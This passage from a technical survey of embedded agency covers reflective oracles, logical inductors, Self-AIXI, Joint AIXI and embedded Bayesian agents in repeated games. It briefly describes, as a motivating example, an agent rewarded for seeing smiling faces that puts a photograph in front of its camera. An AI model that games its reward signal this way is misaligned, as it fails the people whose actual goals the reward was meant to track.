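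Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, started again from the physical world. They first put the agent's code and memory inside the environment, where other processes can change them, but left an outside machine to run the code. Then they removed the outside machine, so that the environment also does the agent's computing. The agent is now just the contents of a block of memory, and its value is

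V(π_1…π_{t−1}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_1…π_{t−1}) × [γ_t u(π_1…π_t) + V(π_1…π_t)]

Here π_t is the contents of the block at time t, and ρ gives the probability that the world will leave the block in that state. The function u scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and γ_t is the importance of time t. The best agent is the π_1 with the highest value among all initial contents up to a fixed number of bits.

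The equation no longer separates actions from observations or alternates between averaging and choosing, as AIXI's does. The only choice is that of the initial program, π_1, before anything happens. Orseau and Ring accept that only whoever writes this program makes a genuine choice, and that the programmers are part of the world too.

They illustrate the definition with the Game of Life. The agent starts as a small square of cells, and a certain pattern inside it is its "heart". The score is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart, so the agent's death is an ordinary event in the grid. The best starting square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. If the square is large enough, it may have to contain something that learns about gliders and avoids them.

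An environment that contains the agent's code can also give that agent less reward than others. For any agent, Orseau and Ring describe a world that gives that agent zero reward forever and every other agent the maximum. So no agent can match every other agent's performance in every world, even in the long run.

The main weakness of the definition is that someone has to supply ρ. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal prior adjusted to include everything people already know. Soares objects that a description of our beliefs about the world explains little about how an agent inside the world should form its own beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant similarly object that the definition relies on a superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and picks an agent to put in it. The definition identifies the best program without explaining how that program should reason.

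Treating the agent as an ordinary part of the world also creates new problems. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that can modify themselves and use formal logic to reason about their future versions. In one model, simple approaches let an agent put off an important task forever, because each version relies on a later one to do it.

### Naturalized induction

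Bensinger used the name *naturalized induction* for reasoning that AIXI lacks, in which an agent learns about a physical world that includes itself and uses bridge hypotheses to connect physical states to percepts. Soares tried to state this problem as exactly as Solomonoff had stated his. Solomonoff's problem has clear answers to three questions, but Soares found none of those answers satisfactory for an embedded agent.

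| Question | Solomonoff's answer | Difficulty for an embedded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which worlds are possible? | All programs that print a sequence | Almost none of them contain the agent, and nobody has defined exactly what containing it means |
| What counts as learning well? | Giving high probability to the bits that appear | The agent can build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict |
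| How probable is each world at the start? | 2⁻ⁿ for a program of n bits | Real physics might not be a program, and other kinds of world have no agreed measure of simplicity |

Soares's second problem concerns action, and the Heating Up game is one part of it. The other part is that AIXI maximizes a number in its percepts, whereas people usually want something to be true of the world. An agent rewarded when its camera shows smiling faces can put a photograph in front of the lens. If people instead want the agent to make diamond, they can define it as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, but someone must then find the carbon atoms in whatever world model the agent has learned. If that model is a program for quantum mechanics, it may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to an atom.

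Demski and Garrabrant's survey, which first appeared in 2018, adds obstacles that arise once the agent is in its own model. In one example, an agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note and wants as much money as possible. If it knows itself well enough to be certain it will take the ten, it gives taking the five a probability of zero. The expected result of taking the five is then zero divided by zero. AIXI doesn't have this problem, because it gives its own actions no probabilities.

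Agents that reason by proof can do worse, and take the five. Suppose the agent searches for a proof of the sentence "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing", and takes the five if it finds one. A proof would make the sentence true, because the agent would then take the five, and in logic any statement that begins "if I take the ten" is true when the agent doesn't take the ten. The logician Martin Löb showed that a sentence is provable whenever one can prove that it is true if it is provable. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the five. Further reasoning doesn't change the choice, because the proof contains no error.

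An embedded agent is also uncertain about logic. It can't work out everything its theories imply, so it needs probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable set of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a rich enough theory. If the agent simply applies Bayes's rule to each theorem it proves, its beliefs can swing back and forth without settling. The agent also needs rough models of tables and chairs alongside exact models of particles, and a way to move between them when they disagree.

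Demski and Garrabrant accept that AIXI is useful as an ideal, but object that it idealises a different problem from the one an agent inside the world faces. They aren't asking for a method that would run on a real computer, since even an agent with unlimited computing power would need a way to include itself in its model. If two agents each try to predict the other by running its program, each simulation contains another simulation and neither agent ever finishes. Fallenstein and colleagues invented reflective oracles, which avoid this loop by sometimes answering at random, though the agents that use them still need unlimited computing power.

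## How a model can contain the predictor that uses it, 1993 to 2025

Game theorists studied this loop before AI researchers did, because a player in a game has to predict opponents who are also predicting the player. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player sees everyone's past actions, knows its own payoffs and starts with probabilities for the strategies the others might be using. It updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, the players learn to predict one another. Their play then comes close to a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

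The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large list of strategies for which Kalai and Lehrer's condition holds. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) explain why this is hard in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Players expect one another to use strategies on the list, but each player actually plays the best reply to those expectations, so the list must contain the best replies too.

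The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a small example in which the best replies to a list of strategies are also on the list. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. For each number t, the list contains the strategy that cooperates until round t and then defects for ever, starting earlier if the other player defects first. It also contains the strategy that never defects first. After any defection, every strategy on the list defects for ever, so the best reply is to do the same. Before that, the best reply is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, which is also a strategy on the list.

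Adding a single strategy can spoil this. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. If it is on the list, a player who has defected may want to cooperate again, in case the other player follows. But no strategy on the list cooperates right after the other player has defected, so the list no longer contains the best reply.

Making the list much larger doesn't help by itself. A list of every computable strategy leaves out the strategy of a Bayesian who reasons about that list, for much the same reason that Putnam's opponent defeats every computable predictor. A list of all strategies, computable or not, is too large for any prior to give each one a positive probability.

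Two impossibility results made the problem look worse. Both apply to *matching pennies*, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that, in games like this, no list of strategies can meet four conditions. First, the players must learn to predict each other. Second, each must have a nearly best reply on the list. Third, making a simple change to a strategy on the list, such as swapping heads and tails, must give another strategy on the list. Fourth, for every strategy that randomises, the list must contain a deterministic one whose every action the randomising strategy would take with at least some fixed probability.

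Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) added a tiny random amount to each payoff in a game. A rational player chooses randomly between heads and tails only if both have exactly the same expected value, and the random amounts make an exact tie infinitely unlikely, so the players don't randomize. But if a player's next move is certain and the opponent can predict it, the opponent will exploit it. So at least one player must be failing to predict the other or ignoring their own predictions.

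### An oracle that can answer questions about its users

More computing power doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano imagine two programs playing matching pennies, with unlimited time and knowledge of each other's code. If each runs the other to predict its move, neither finishes. Even if both could predict correctly, no pair of definite moves would be consistent, because whichever player was about to lose would switch. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines which ordinary programs stop, would let a program predict ordinary programs, but not an opponent that also consults a halting oracle.

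Fallenstein and colleagues therefore designed an oracle for programs that may consult that same oracle. A question to it consists of a program M, which may toss coins, and a fraction p. The question is whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. If M always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers 1, meaning yes.
- If it is less than p, the oracle answers 0, meaning no.
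- If it is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random with any probability.

Each call is independent, so a program that makes the same call twice may get two different answers. By varying p, a program can still find any other program's probabilities to any precision. Ten calls that each halve the remaining range narrow a probability to within about a thousandth.

Programs that may run forever need a further rule. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.5 and no for every p above 0.7. It switches from yes to no somewhere between those values, and the switching point determines how the remaining 0.2 of probability is divided between the two outputs.

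### A program that does the opposite

The obvious way to break such an oracle is to write a program M that queries it about M's own output and then does the opposite. A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code. M queries whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. The table compares some values of q with what the rules require.

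| Oracle says yes with probability | M outputs 1 with probability | Answer the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always no |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | always no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | either, at random |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | always yes |
| 0 | 1 | always yes |

Only the middle row is consistent. The oracle tosses a fair coin, so M outputs 1 with probability 1/2. The rules permit the coin toss because this is exactly the probability in the question. If the probability in the question were 0.8 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.2, and M would output 1 with probability 0.8.

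A graph shows why this works. The horizontal axis is q and the vertical axis is M's probability of outputting 1, so M's behaviour is a straight line falling from 1 to 0. The rules allow the lower half of the left edge, where the oracle always says no, and the upper half of the right edge, where it always says yes. They also allow any q at height 1/2, which gives a horizontal segment joining the two halves. M's line crosses this segment at its midpoint. If the oracle had to give definite answers, the segment would be missing and the line would not meet any allowed point.

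An actual oracle has to follow the rules for infinitely many programs at once. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a candidate by two infinite tables, one with the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question and one with the probability that each program outputs 1. For any pair of tables, they define a set of permitted successors. A successor's answers must follow the rules, given the old output probabilities. Its output probability for each program must be the average of the old ones for the states the program might reach after one more step of computation. A pair that is one of its own permitted successors is a reflective oracle.

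An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires that every pair of tables has at least one permitted successor, that any mixture of two permitted successors is also permitted, and that when a sequence of pairs and a sequence of their successors both converge, the limit of the successors is permitted for the limit of the pairs. The second condition holds because answers may be random.

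### Agents that reason about other agents

An agent with this oracle can choose an action without running anyone else's program. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected values of action 0 and action 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is more than 1/2. Suppose action 0 brings $20, which the agent values at 1, and action 1 brings $15, which it values at 0.75. The program outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. Because the agent calls the oracle only once, it always finishes, and other agents can safely include it in their models.

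In matching pennies, the first player shows heads if the second is more likely to show heads than tails, and the second shows heads if the first is more likely to show tails. The only consistent answers make both players show heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play an equilibrium. The players here are programs like everything else in the world, whereas ordinary game theory has to list them separately.

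The choice of oracle matters when a game has several equilibria. For example, if two drivers have to keep to the same side of the road, both keep left under one reflective oracle and both keep right under another. They coordinate because they consult the same oracle, not because either has learned the other's habits.

### Reflective AIXI

These agents made single decisions. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor extended the idea to Solomonoff induction and AIXI in the same year, and Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein worked out the proofs in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their agent considers every environment that a coin-tossing program with a reflective oracle can produce, and weights them with a universal prior. Such programs lose probability when they never produce another symbol. The oracle redistributes that probability, so every hypothesis is an ordinary probability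 distribution rather than just a semimeasure.

A program with the oracle can compute the mixture of all these environments, so the mixture is itself one of them. Such a program can also compute the best policy for any environment on the list, by the same comparison of two actions. Each agent's list therefore includes environments that contain other agents of this kind. AIXI has no such guarantee, because its hypotheses do not include a neighbour that runs AIXI.

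This changes what happens against an opponent like Putnam's. Suppose the opponent has a copy of the predictor's program and the same oracle. At each step it uses the oracle to check whether the predictor gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, then writes 0 if so and 1 if not. This opponent is now among the predictor's hypotheses. If its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the convergence theorem limits the expected total squared error to about 35. Whenever the predictor's probability differs from 1/2, the opponent's digit is certain and the predictor is off by more than 1/2, which adds more than 1/4 to the total. This can therefore happen at most about 140 times on average. At the remaining steps the predictor assigns exactly 1/2, the oracle answers at random, and the opponent can do no better than toss a coin.

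A grain of truth does not guarantee good play if the players have to discover which game they are in. Leike and colleagues give the example of two reflective Bayesians who play matching pennies without knowing the rules. Both have dogmatic priors, like those Leike and Hutter had used against AIXI, under which any departure from a habit probably leads to zero reward forever. One player repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two rounds in three. The other always plays heads and wins one in three. It could win every round by changing its play, but its prior makes trying seem too risky.

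*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap by making agents explore. The agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this, then in any computable game the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist.

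Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 proof, found that it had not properly settled Kalai and Lehrer's original question about Bayesians in a known repeated game. They settled it by constructing one strategy, computable with the oracle, that dominates every other such strategy. Players who use it to model each opponent, and play their best response, come arbitrarily close to equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the next round end up playing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian never needs to randomise. The randomness comes from the oracle, which breaks exact ties between the two actions.

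This construction violates assumptions behind both impossibility results. Nachbar's conditions require every randomising strategy to have a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions the randomising strategy might take. But one strategy on the new list queries the oracle at step t to find what the t-th program would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy on the list is the t-th program for some t, and at that step it takes an action the contrary strategy never takes, so it can't be the counterpart. Foster and Young's argument needs payoffs altered by arbitrary real numbers, most of which no program can produce, even with the oracle. The probabilities the oracle assigns to programs that don't stop are also not fully determined, and this can make the values of heads and tails exactly equal.

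### The cost of the oracle

No computer can implement a reflective oracle, because some of its answers are uncomputable. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one such oracle is limit-computable, which is less demanding than the original existence proof suggested. Their program numbers all questions and builds a table of answers. At stage k it covers the first k questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and runs each program for k steps to check for rule violations. If it finds a violation that no extension of the table can repair, it changes earlier entries. Each entry has only finitely many possible values at each stage, and the existence proof guarantees that some sequence of extensions never fails, so the table eventually settles.

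The program can't detect when an entry has settled, so Sterkenburg's complaint about M's forecasts applies here too. Even the first ten questions have more than 10³⁰ possible tables. The result also shows that this oracle can't serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a program could use it to determine when the table has settled, and then calculate the probability that the oracle answers yes to the question "Is this program more likely than not to output 1?" The program could then output 0 if that probability is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Its output would be certain, so the rules would require the oracle to give a definite answer, and either answer would be wrong.

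Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players consult the same oracle. They suggest, only tentatively, that members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind might do something similar. The assumption is easier to accept for an agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings.

### Pricing sentences that nobody has proved

Reflective oracles leave out the time a calculation takes. Someone who knows that a computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even has all the information needed to predict its output, but may still be unsure of it because they haven't done the calculation. Jaynes's robot cannot have this kind of uncertainty, because it must already be as sure of the right answer as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

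*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for reasoners who haven't finished the calculation. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 0.7. The reasoner posts new prices every day, while a slow process publishes proofs. By day n, for example, the process might have published every theorem with a proof of up to n characters.

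A trader is a program that reads the prices and places orders. The time it takes to work out its orders on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. These gains and losses are calculated each day under every assignment of true and false that the theorems published so far allow. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

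If the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a proof appears on day 10, a trader who buys one share a day has risked five dollars by then, and is 500 dollars ahead after a thousand days. A logical inductor must therefore raise the price towards a dollar. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If arithmetic proves that at least one of two sentences is true, but not which, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares in each for five dollars, and together the shares are worth at least ten.

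The prices also have to settle. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could make at least 20 cents on each swing by buying low and selling high. This rules out the endless oscillation that can result from applying Bayes's rule to each theorem as it appears. In the limit, the prices obey all the laws of probability.

The reasoner often has to get patterns right long before it has the proofs. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and take vastly longer on each new input. By day n, a logical inductor gives a probability close to 1 to the statement that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2, even if the calculation will run for another million years. If no fast method can predict the digits of π, the inductor eventually gives each possible value of a distant digit a probability of about 10 per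 cent.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable logical inductor. Each day their algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders, limits each one to a budget, combines their orders and looks for prices at which the combined trader can't make a worthwhile profit. The prices and orders depend on each other, and a sentence can also be about its own price. For example, a sentence could be true if and only if it costs less than 50 cents today. A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 or above would profit at every possible price. The definition therefore requires orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once, much as Kakutani's theorem did for the oracle's answers.

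### What a logical inductor knows about itself

A computable logical inductor is a program, so sentences about its prices are sentences about a computation. Suppose a fast program can generate a list of statements, one for each day, that the day's price for some sentence lies between two bounds. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor comes to assign probabilities near 1 to the true statements and near 0 to the false ones, except when the price is very close to a bound. The excluded margin shrinks over time.

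This exclusion lets it survive paradoxes. One example is the sentence "on day n, this sentence costs less than 80 cents", with a new version for every n. If the price were noticeably below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it. If it were noticeably above, they would sell. The prices converge to 80 cents, so close that no fast trader can tell which side they are on. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how sure you are that you will be less than 80 per cent sure of this very claim at ten tomorrow. The program that did the opposite of the oracle's answer about 0.8 also ended up at 0.8, though there the oracle's coin toss, rather than the traders' limited precision, concealed the answer.

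The inductor also comes to trust its later probabilities. Its probability for a sentence approaches the probability it expects, on average, to give that sentence at a later date. Conditional on its later probability for a sentence being above 95 per cent, it gives that sentence a probability of at least about 95 per cent now. Paradoxical sentences are an exception, because the inductor can sometimes predict that its later probability will be wrong.

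Logical induction also includes ordinary prediction. If the language has symbols for an unknown sequence of bits, the limiting prices dominate M, so they give positive probability to every sequence that M does. A world that contains a computable logical inductor is computable if the rest of it is, so the limiting prices give that world positive probability. Solomonoff's reasoner lacks this property because no computable world can contain it. But the inductor has only the prices it has computed so far, and those can be far from the limit.

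Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently, and the theorems describe what happens eventually, without useful limits on how long it takes. For example, a logical inductor would still count as one if every price it set on day 23 were changed to zero.

### What each route gives an embedded agent

Reflective oracles and logical inductors give Emmy, the robot inside her world, different things.

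| | Reflective oracle | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Can a computer run it? | No, only approach its answers without knowing how close they are | Yes, but very inefficiently |
| Its own calculations | Probabilities to any precision, at no cost in time | Uncertain, with errors that shrink in the long run |
| Other reasoners like itself | Among its hypotheses if they share the oracle | Programs whose outputs it learns to predict as far as fast traders can |
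| Choosing actions | Picks the best action, given what would follow each one | No method |

Reflective oracles are more useful than logical induction for understanding how ideal agents would act toward one another. But logical induction treats unfinished calculation as a source of uncertainty, so it is closer to the problem facing a robot that has to form beliefs before it has finished thinking.

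Reflective AIXI and logical inductors both still keep part of the agent outside its world. Reflective AIXI's hypotheses can contain other agents' calculations, but they take its own actions as inputs, as AIXI's do, so they don't treat its choice as an event with physical causes. It avoids the puzzle of the five- and ten-dollar notes only because someone has already specified what would follow from each action. It can represent an anvil falling on the machine that runs it no better than AIXI could. A logical inductor receives its theorems and its growing supply of computing time from outside and doesn't decide what to think about, so it offers no strategy for the Heating Up game, in which the agent has to find a calculation that gives off less heat. Wyeth and colleagues also apply reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions along with its percepts.

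## Agents that predict their own actions, 2023 to 2026

AIXI plans by working out the best action for every situation it might reach and assuming that it will take that action. People can't plan this way. Someone who moves abroad for a job, for example, can only guess whether they will learn the language. In 2023 Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own behaviour from its past actions. Wyeth and colleagues think this arguably describes human planning too, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

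Self-AIXI has two mixtures. One is a mixture of environments, as in AIXI, and its weights change when a percept arrives. The other, the *self-model*, is a mixture of policies, and its weights change when the agent acts. For each possible action, the agent calculates the expected reward of taking that action now and then behaving as the self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected reward.

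Suppose the agent can go left for a reward of 1, or go right into a room where pressing a button gives a reward of 3. AIXI values going right at 3. If the self-model gives pressing the button a probability of 0.5, Self-AIXI values going right at 1.5, which is still more than 1, so it goes right. In the room it presses the button for the reward of 3, and the self-model learns from this. At first the agent plans only one step ahead. Once the self-model has learned to predict the resulting choices, planning one step ahead with those predictions works like planning two steps ahead, and further learning extends this to more steps.

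Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions. One, called a grain of truth, is that the agent's own policy is among the policies it considers. Wyeth and colleagues showed that a reflective oracle can guarantee this, as did Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Another assumption is that the behaviour the self-model predicts does not fall much further short of the best behaviour after an unusual action than after a usual one.

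If the self-model in the button example initially gives only a 0.2 probability to pressing the button, going right is worth 0.6, so the agent goes left every time and never discovers that it would have pressed the button. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's prior doesn't rule out such traps. For some reference machines, there is a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never acts as well as its own beliefs about the environment would allow, even though the truth is among its hypotheses.

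Planning two steps ahead would solve the button problem, but the proof shows that an agent planning any fixed number of steps ahead can still fail. Meulemans and colleagues therefore design agents that plan further ahead over time. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes a simpler fix, in which the agent picks a random action a small fraction of the time. The agent then sometimes goes right and presses the button, so its self-model can learn what the agent does there. With this change, the agent's behaviour eventually comes close to the best possible, without the assumption about unusual actions.

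Self-AIXI updates its two mixtures separately. It uses its actions as evidence about its policy but not about its environment, so it still treats the source of its actions as separate from the world.

### One distribution for actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter removed this separation in the most direct way. Their Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's M to the whole record of actions and percepts, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on, so each of its hypotheses outputs both. To predict what would follow an action a, the agent conditions on it:

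P(e | history, a) = M(history, a, e) / M(history, a)

It then plans with these probabilities much as AIXI does. Unlike AIXI, it gives a program credit for correctly predicting the agent's choices.

Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can produce, so no hypothesis generates the actual record and the convergence theorem doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter couldn't find a useful guarantee about the actions, and they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

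Wyeth and Hutter's test case is a very simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives a reward equal to its choice. AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes, because a very short program can compute the reward from the action. Joint AIXI may fail to learn it. Wyeth and Hutter use a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that for some sequences of actions, the probability M assigns to the correct reward never settles near 1, and the product of these probabilities over all steps falls to zero. Such a sequence of actions must be incomputable, because otherwise a program could generate all the actions and rewards, and M would learn to predict them.

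At the echo positions in the 2011 theorem, M's probabilities for 0 and 1 repeatedly add up to noticeably less than 1, because programs that stop producing output keep a share of the weight. Solomonoff's limit on this missing probability covers only computable sources, so it doesn't apply here. But if Joint AIXI uses his rescaling, which makes its forecasts add up to 1, its probability for the correct percept converges to 1 in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, no matter who chooses the actions. Bauwens and Kuznetsov suspect that the failure without rescaling affects some versions of M but not all.

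Nobody has proved that the rescaled version learns a partly random environment, such as an echo that is right nine times in ten, and Wyeth and Hutter think such a result is unlikely. It is also unknown whether Joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions itself. If it learned that 1 is always rewarded and chose 1 from then on, its actions would be computable and the failure could not occur. But this is a guess about one easy environment, and nobody has proved what the agent does in general.

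Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise that turns each joint hypothesis into a model of percepts given actions and updates its weight only on how well it predicts the percepts. The resulting mixture dominates AIXI's prior, so it learns the echo under any actions. But a hypothesis gains no weight for predicting the agent's actions, and that gain was much of the reason for predicting them.

### What it costs to explain one's own actions

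Even when forecasts converge, their cumulative error may be large. In November 2026 Bauwens and Kuznetsov studied sequences in which a computable rule fixes some digits and leaves the rest free. In their simplest case every digit appears twice, as in 00 11 00 00 11, and they ask how well M predicts the second digit of each pair. This is the echo environment again, with the first digit as the action and the second as the reward.

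With rescaled forecasts, the errors on the second digits go to zero. The 2011 paper had already stated this, but it relied on a proof from a private communication, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov found no public version. Their own proof also gives convergence rates, but these are poor, and for some sequences the sum of the errors is infinite.

A made-up example shows how the extra errors can arise. Program A models each action as a coin toss and predicts that every echo will be correct. Program B, which is 14 bits longer, lists the next ten actions and predicts that the tenth echo will fail. If the agent happens to take those ten actions, B gains ten bits on A for predicting them, which leaves it four bits behind. With just these two programs, the agent then gives a failed tenth echo a probability of 1/17, or about 6 per cent. If the agent treated its actions as inputs that the programs don't have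 to predict, B would gain nothing, and the probability would stay at about 0.006 per cent.

The tenth echo is correct, which rules out B. But other programs list longer runs of actions and predict a failure at the end, and some of them can replace B. If the actions are computable, a program that generates them all eventually takes over, and the total error stays finite. For some incomputable sequences, programs keep replacing one another forever.

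Bauwens and Kuznetsov apply this to the sunrise puzzle. Suppose someone watches the sun rise every day and also receives data from a black box with no known connection to the sun. That person might become almost certain that the sun will fail to rise some day, even as the probability they give to a failure tomorrow shrinks towards zero. Without the box, they would firmly expect the sun to rise for ever.

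The damage can grow very slowly, though. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove growth proportional to log N / log log N for N digits, a ratio that is only about 8 when N is a trillion. Streams that make an eventual failure certain also have probability zero under every computable source. The sum of the *squared* errors is always finite, although their best bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the rule. If the rule computes each answer from the latest input alone, within a fixed time limit, their bound grows only as a power of the length.

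These problems disappear when the free digits are treated as inputs. If a k-bit rule computes each answer from the latest input, the errors then stay within k ln 2 plus a constant, the same limit that holds for computable sequences. This is true for any inputs, even without rescaling. AIXI's prior already treats actions as inputs.

None of these theorems is about an agent that chooses its own actions, so applying them to one is an inference. They suggest that if an agent's hypotheses are too weak to generate its own actions, programs that explain a few of those actions by luck can distort its forecasts about everything else. AIXI avoids this problem by leaving itself out of its model, but an agent that includes itself needs hypotheses strong enough to generate its own behaviour.

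### Universes that include the agent

Meulemans and colleagues build such hypotheses. They define a *universe* as a process that generates the agent's actions and percepts together, along with any other agents and how they learn. An *embedded Bayesian agent* starts with a prior over universes and updates it twice each round, when it acts and when it receives a percept.

If the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, its forecasts of the entire future, including both its actions and its percepts, converge to the true probabilities. This requires no assumption that the future will resemble the past. But it is harder to include the true universe among the hypotheses than to include an ordinary environment, because the universe contains the agent, and the agent's behaviour depends on its prior. Changing the prior to include the true universe may change how the agent acts, which would make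 a different universe the true one.

Reflective oracles solve this problem, as they did for reflective AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues also offer an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*. It is a mixture of all universes that programs can produce with the help of one particular oracle, and that oracle answers questions about the mixture itself. A question consists of a history h, a bit b and a fraction p:

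"After h, does the mixture give b a probability greater than p?"

The oracle answers by the same rules as a reflective oracle. The mixture depends on what the programs do, which depends on the oracle's answers, which depend on the mixture. Meulemans and colleagues prove that at least one consistent combination of the three exists. An agent that uses this mixture can therefore be part of one of the universes in it.

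A program may stop producing output, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can sum to less than 1. A reflective oracle divides the missing probability between 0 and 1, while the other kind of oracle, the reflective universal inductor, leaves it out, as Solomonoff's M does. Meulemans and colleagues assign it to a special symbol, which means that the universe, including the agent, has ceased to exist.

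In principle this could help with the anvil problem, because a universe can contain the computer that produces the agent's actions. What the agent learned from watching anvils stop other machines would then apply to its own computer.

The new oracle has two restrictions that reflective oracles lack. All agents that use it must have the same prior, and each program must fix in advance how many questions it will ask before its next bit. The second restriction rules out planning over an unlimited future, so agents have to plan a finite number of steps ahead, with small errors, and over time plan further ahead and reduce the errors.

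Both versions need a way to evaluate actions that the agent is sure it won't take. Otherwise they divide by zero, as in the puzzle of the five- and ten-dollar notes. Meulemans and colleagues require every finite history to have nonzero probability, and including one completely random universe among the hypotheses is enough to ensure this. The calculation is then possible, but its result may not be sensible. If nearly all the universes in which the agent takes the five are strange, its estimate of what would follow comes from those universes, and it never tests that estimate by taking the five.

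### One's own action as evidence

Because the agent treats its own actions as evidence, choosing an action can change its beliefs about the rest of the world. This matters most when the world contains similar agents. Suppose two copies of one program play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what it would cause. Neither copy can influence the other's choice, and defecting earns one point more whatever the other does, so this theory recommends defecting. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action the agent would be happiest to learn it had taken. Here that is cooperating, because the copies almost certainly make the same choice, and each earns 2 points if both cooperate but 1 if both defect. Embedded Bayesian agents reason evidentially,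 but Self-AIXI can't, because its actions give it no evidence about its environment. Wyeth and colleagues describe one definition of Self-AIXI as "a kind of one-step causal decision theorist".

Meulemans and colleagues analyze a version in which the copies don't know that they are copies. They play many rounds, but each cares only about its score in the current round, so neither has any reason to build a reputation. Each starts with probability α that the other runs the same policy and probability 1 − α that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same prior. Cooperating earns 2 points instead of 1 if the other is a copy, and one point less than defecting if it is unrelated. The agent therefore cooperates once it assigns a probability above one half to facing a copy.

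The agents have the same prior and break ties in the same way, so they always act alike, and each match is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the prior would have defected in every round so far. The probability of a copy is then

α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

For example, suppose that α is 0.1 and that in each of the first few rounds, half of the policies that have always defected until then would stop.

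| Rounds of joint defection | m | Probability of a copy | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | defect |
| 1 | 1/2 | 18% | defect |
| 2 | 1/4 | 31% | defect |
| 3 | 1/8 | 47% | defect |
| 4 | 1/16 | 64% | cooperate |

From the fifth round on, both cooperate forever. But if policies that never stop defecting have at least one ninth of the prior weight, m never falls low enough and the agents defect forever. Both outcomes are stable, and the prior alone determines which one occurs. In each, the agents' forecasts come true and each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs.

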